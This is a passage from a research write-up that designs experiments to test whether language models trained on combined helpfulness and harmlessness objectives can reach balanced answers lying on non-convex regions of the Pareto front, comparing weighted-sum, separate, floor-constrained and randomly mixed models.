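With 500 answers, the standard error of each percentage is at most 2.2 points, so the test can easily distinguish most of these predictions. In the version without an inward curve, the weighted-sum figure should rise from 11% to 71%. If it does, the scores are the reason the first weighted-sum model avoided these answers, since nothing else changed.

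The second row tests the distinction between average scores and the scores of individual responses, which papers on language models often leave out. A model that lists one fact half the time and four facts the other half has average scores of (0.6, 0.6). At equal weights, the Tchebycheff cost of these averages is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for always listing two facts. Training on average scores should therefore teach the model to alternate between one fact and four. The coverage proof by Kubo and colleagues is also about average scores.

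HoE, the method in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), uses Tchebycheff scalarization to capture non-convex regions of the front. It too applies this scalarization to average rewards. This test would show whether such training produces intermediate answers or only a mixture of more extreme ones.

If a trained model falls short of these predictions, step 4 helps explain why. A response the model gives 5% of the time will almost certainly appear among 128 samples, but one it gives 0.1% of the time has only about a 12% chance of appearing. Repeating the training with larger and smaller adapters would show whether limited capacity is responsible.

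Researchers have run similar tests outside text. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), 100 runs with different weighted sums of two objectives reached only the two ends of a synthetic front that curves inward. A method that balanced the two objectives' gradients gave results clustered in the middle.

Röpke and colleagues compared methods on Deep Sea Treasure by the largest gap between the true front and each method's results. This gap was 0 for two of the three versions of their own method, IPRO, and averaged 5.2 and 28.6 for two methods based on weighted sums. On Minecart, whose designers gave it a convex front, the weighted-sum methods did slightly better, with gaps of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. None of these studies deliberately included a non-convex region in a text task.

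### Second test: real requests

The second test uses real helpfulness and harmlessness data, where nobody knows the front. It compares four approaches built on the same language model:

- **One conditioned model**, trained on weighted sums with the weight in its prompt.
- **Separate models**, each trained for one of eleven weights.
- **Floor models**, each trained to maximize helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a set level.
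- **A random mixture** of the separate models for w = 0 and w = 1. Before each request, the software draws a random number to decide which of the two answers, the same construction that Zhong and colleagues use in their convexity proof.

Each approach trains on the same total number of scored responses. If the total is 1.1 million, the conditioned model uses all of them and each of the eleven separate models gets 100,000. This shows which approach makes the best use of a fixed number of responses, but it may leave the separate models undertrained. Researchers should then continue training the separate models until their weighted scores stop rising, to estimate what is achievable.

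The evaluation would work as follows:

1. **Choose the prompts.** Use 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts that no model saw in training, and report the two groups separately. A single average can make needless refusals look like part of the trade-off.
2. **Sweep the weights.** Start with 21 evenly spaced weights. Where two neighbouring results are further apart than a tenth of the front's length, add a weight halfway between them, and repeat until the gap closes or the weights differ by only 0.001.
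3. **Test unseen weights.** Leave weights between 0.35 and 0.45 out of training, then compare results inside and just outside that range.
4. **Repeat the training.** Use five seeds, with error bars that include differences between seeds as well as between prompts.
5. **Repeat the responses.** At five weights, draw 20 responses to each of 500 prompts.
6. **Score everything again.** Use reward models that played no part in training, then human raters.

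The sweep has to be fine because behaviour can change quickly near some weights, as in the earlier refuse-or-comply example. The prompt therefore has to allow weights such as 49.5%. SURF, the method from Jiang and colleagues, chooses weights on the same principle.

A fine sweep also needs many prompts, or noise in the scores will cause it to add weights. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, the standard error of the average score is 0.19 with 64 prompts and 0.05 with 1,000. Using the same prompts at every weight makes small differences easier to detect.

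### Telling balanced answers from mixtures

Only step 5 shows what individual users get. The table lists three models that all average (0.5, 0.5), and splits the variance of their helpfulness scores into a part between prompts and a part between responses to the same prompt.

| Behaviour | Variance between prompts | Variance within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses half the prompts and fully answers the rest | 0.25 | 0 |
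| Refuses or complies at random each time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives a careful answer every time | 0 | 0 |

Real scores are noisier than these. Researchers can allow for this by measuring the same variances for the two extreme models, and by reading a sample of the responses that score near the middle on both objectives. They can also compare the conditioned model with the random mixture. If the conditioned model's average scores lie on the line between the extremes and its responses vary as much as the mixture's, it gives users no benefit over picking one of the extreme models at random for each response.

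### Searching for balances that no weight selects

The floor models can look for answers that the weighted sum would never choose. For each response, their training reward is:

r_help − λ · max{0, c − r_harm}

Here c is the harmlessness floor and λ is the strength of the penalty. As with the similar penalty in Controllable Preference Optimization, λ has to be large enough to keep full compliance from scoring highest, and the penalty has to apply to each response to rule out mixtures.

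MOPO, a method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), trains language models to maximize one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. It learns from pairs of responses without needing a score for each response. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, its results dominated those of the methods it was compared with. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports fronts for assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries that were as good as or better than those of PARM and RiC. Each point on those fronts is an average over a group of prompts, so the fronts don't show whether individual answers were balanced.

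The remaining problem is where to set the floors, and Röpke and colleagues offer a systematic way to do it. They prove that putting a floor under every objective and maximizing the sum of the scores finds a Pareto optimal policy that exceeds the floors by a set margin, if such a policy exists. The result holds for any class of policies, even when the front curves inwards.

Suppose researchers know only that refusing scores (0, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and complying scores (1, 0). They search between these points and find that partial help scores (0.4, 0.4). Any other point on the front must then be either more harmless and less helpful than partial help, or more helpful and less harmless, which leaves two smaller rectangles to search. If both scores range from 0 to 1, at most 19 searches would find the front to within 0.1.

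This guarantee assumes that every search succeeds when there is something to find, but training a language model can fail. IPRO can correct its records if a later result falls in a region it had marked as empty. For a language model, researchers should repeat each failed search with new seeds before concluding that the region is empty.

### Human ratings

Raters would see two responses to the same prompt from neighbouring preference weights, without knowing the weights. They would say which response is more helpful and, separately, which is safer. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. If raters can't tell the responses from two weights apart, the difference in reward scores between those weights has little value for users.

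Partial answers should be overrepresented among the answers rated, since automated judges disagree about them most. Some raters should know the subject of the dangerous requests, because a layperson may not notice which missing detail makes an answer safe.

*UC-MOA* (2025) ran a user study of how well responses matched stated preferences, and also used reward models to score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *Beyond Compromise* used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as an additional judge. Lee and colleagues ran more of the remaining checks than any other group, using eleven separate models, five seeds and unseen scorers, but their comparison had no floor models or random mixture. No group combined all these checks in one experiment.

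### What each pattern of results would mean

The table lists the main patterns the two tests could produce. In the second test, a balance is missing if the sweep leaves a gap that smaller steps in the weight don't fill.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The separate models have nearly the same scores at every weight | There is hardly any trade-off to cover | Repeat with other scorers and prompts |
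| Floor models find no single responses below the line between neighbouring results | No non-convex region exists for these models and prompts | Confirm that floor models found the planted region in the first test |
| The conditioned and separate models miss the same balance, but a floor model finds it | The weighted sum doesn't select it | Retrain the conditioned model with a floor or a Tchebycheff cost for each response |
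| The conditioned model follows the weight but scores below the separate models | The shared model lacks capacity or needs more training | Train for longer, then enlarge the adapter |
| The separate models differ widely, but the conditioned model's answers barely change | The conditioned model ignores the preference | Measure how the probability of a fixed refusal changes with the weight |
| Results bunch together at first, but finer weights fill the gaps | The model covers the front, but unevenly | Let users choose a position along the front and convert it into a weight |
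| The front is broad under the training scorers but shrinks or folds back under human ratings | The scorers are at fault | Have people compare the responses that the scorers and raters rank differently |

Checking the scorers first makes sense because every other row relies on their scores. If human raters reject the responses at the harmless end of the front, a conditioned model that fails to reach that end may be better for users.

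More than one explanation can apply at once. Suppose the conditioned model never gives partial help, the separate models give it 5% of the time, and a floor model gives it 80% of the time. The weighted sum explains most of the gap between the conditioned model and the floor model, since even the separate models rarely give partial help. But the separate models, trained with the same objective, still give it sometimes and the conditioned model never does, which points to a problem with shared training.

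The first test makes negative results from the second easier to interpret. If floor models find the planted answers with all five seeds but find nothing similar on real requests, a non-convex region is less likely to exist for those requests. If they find the planted answers with only two of five seeds, a failed search on real requests is weak evidence against such a region.
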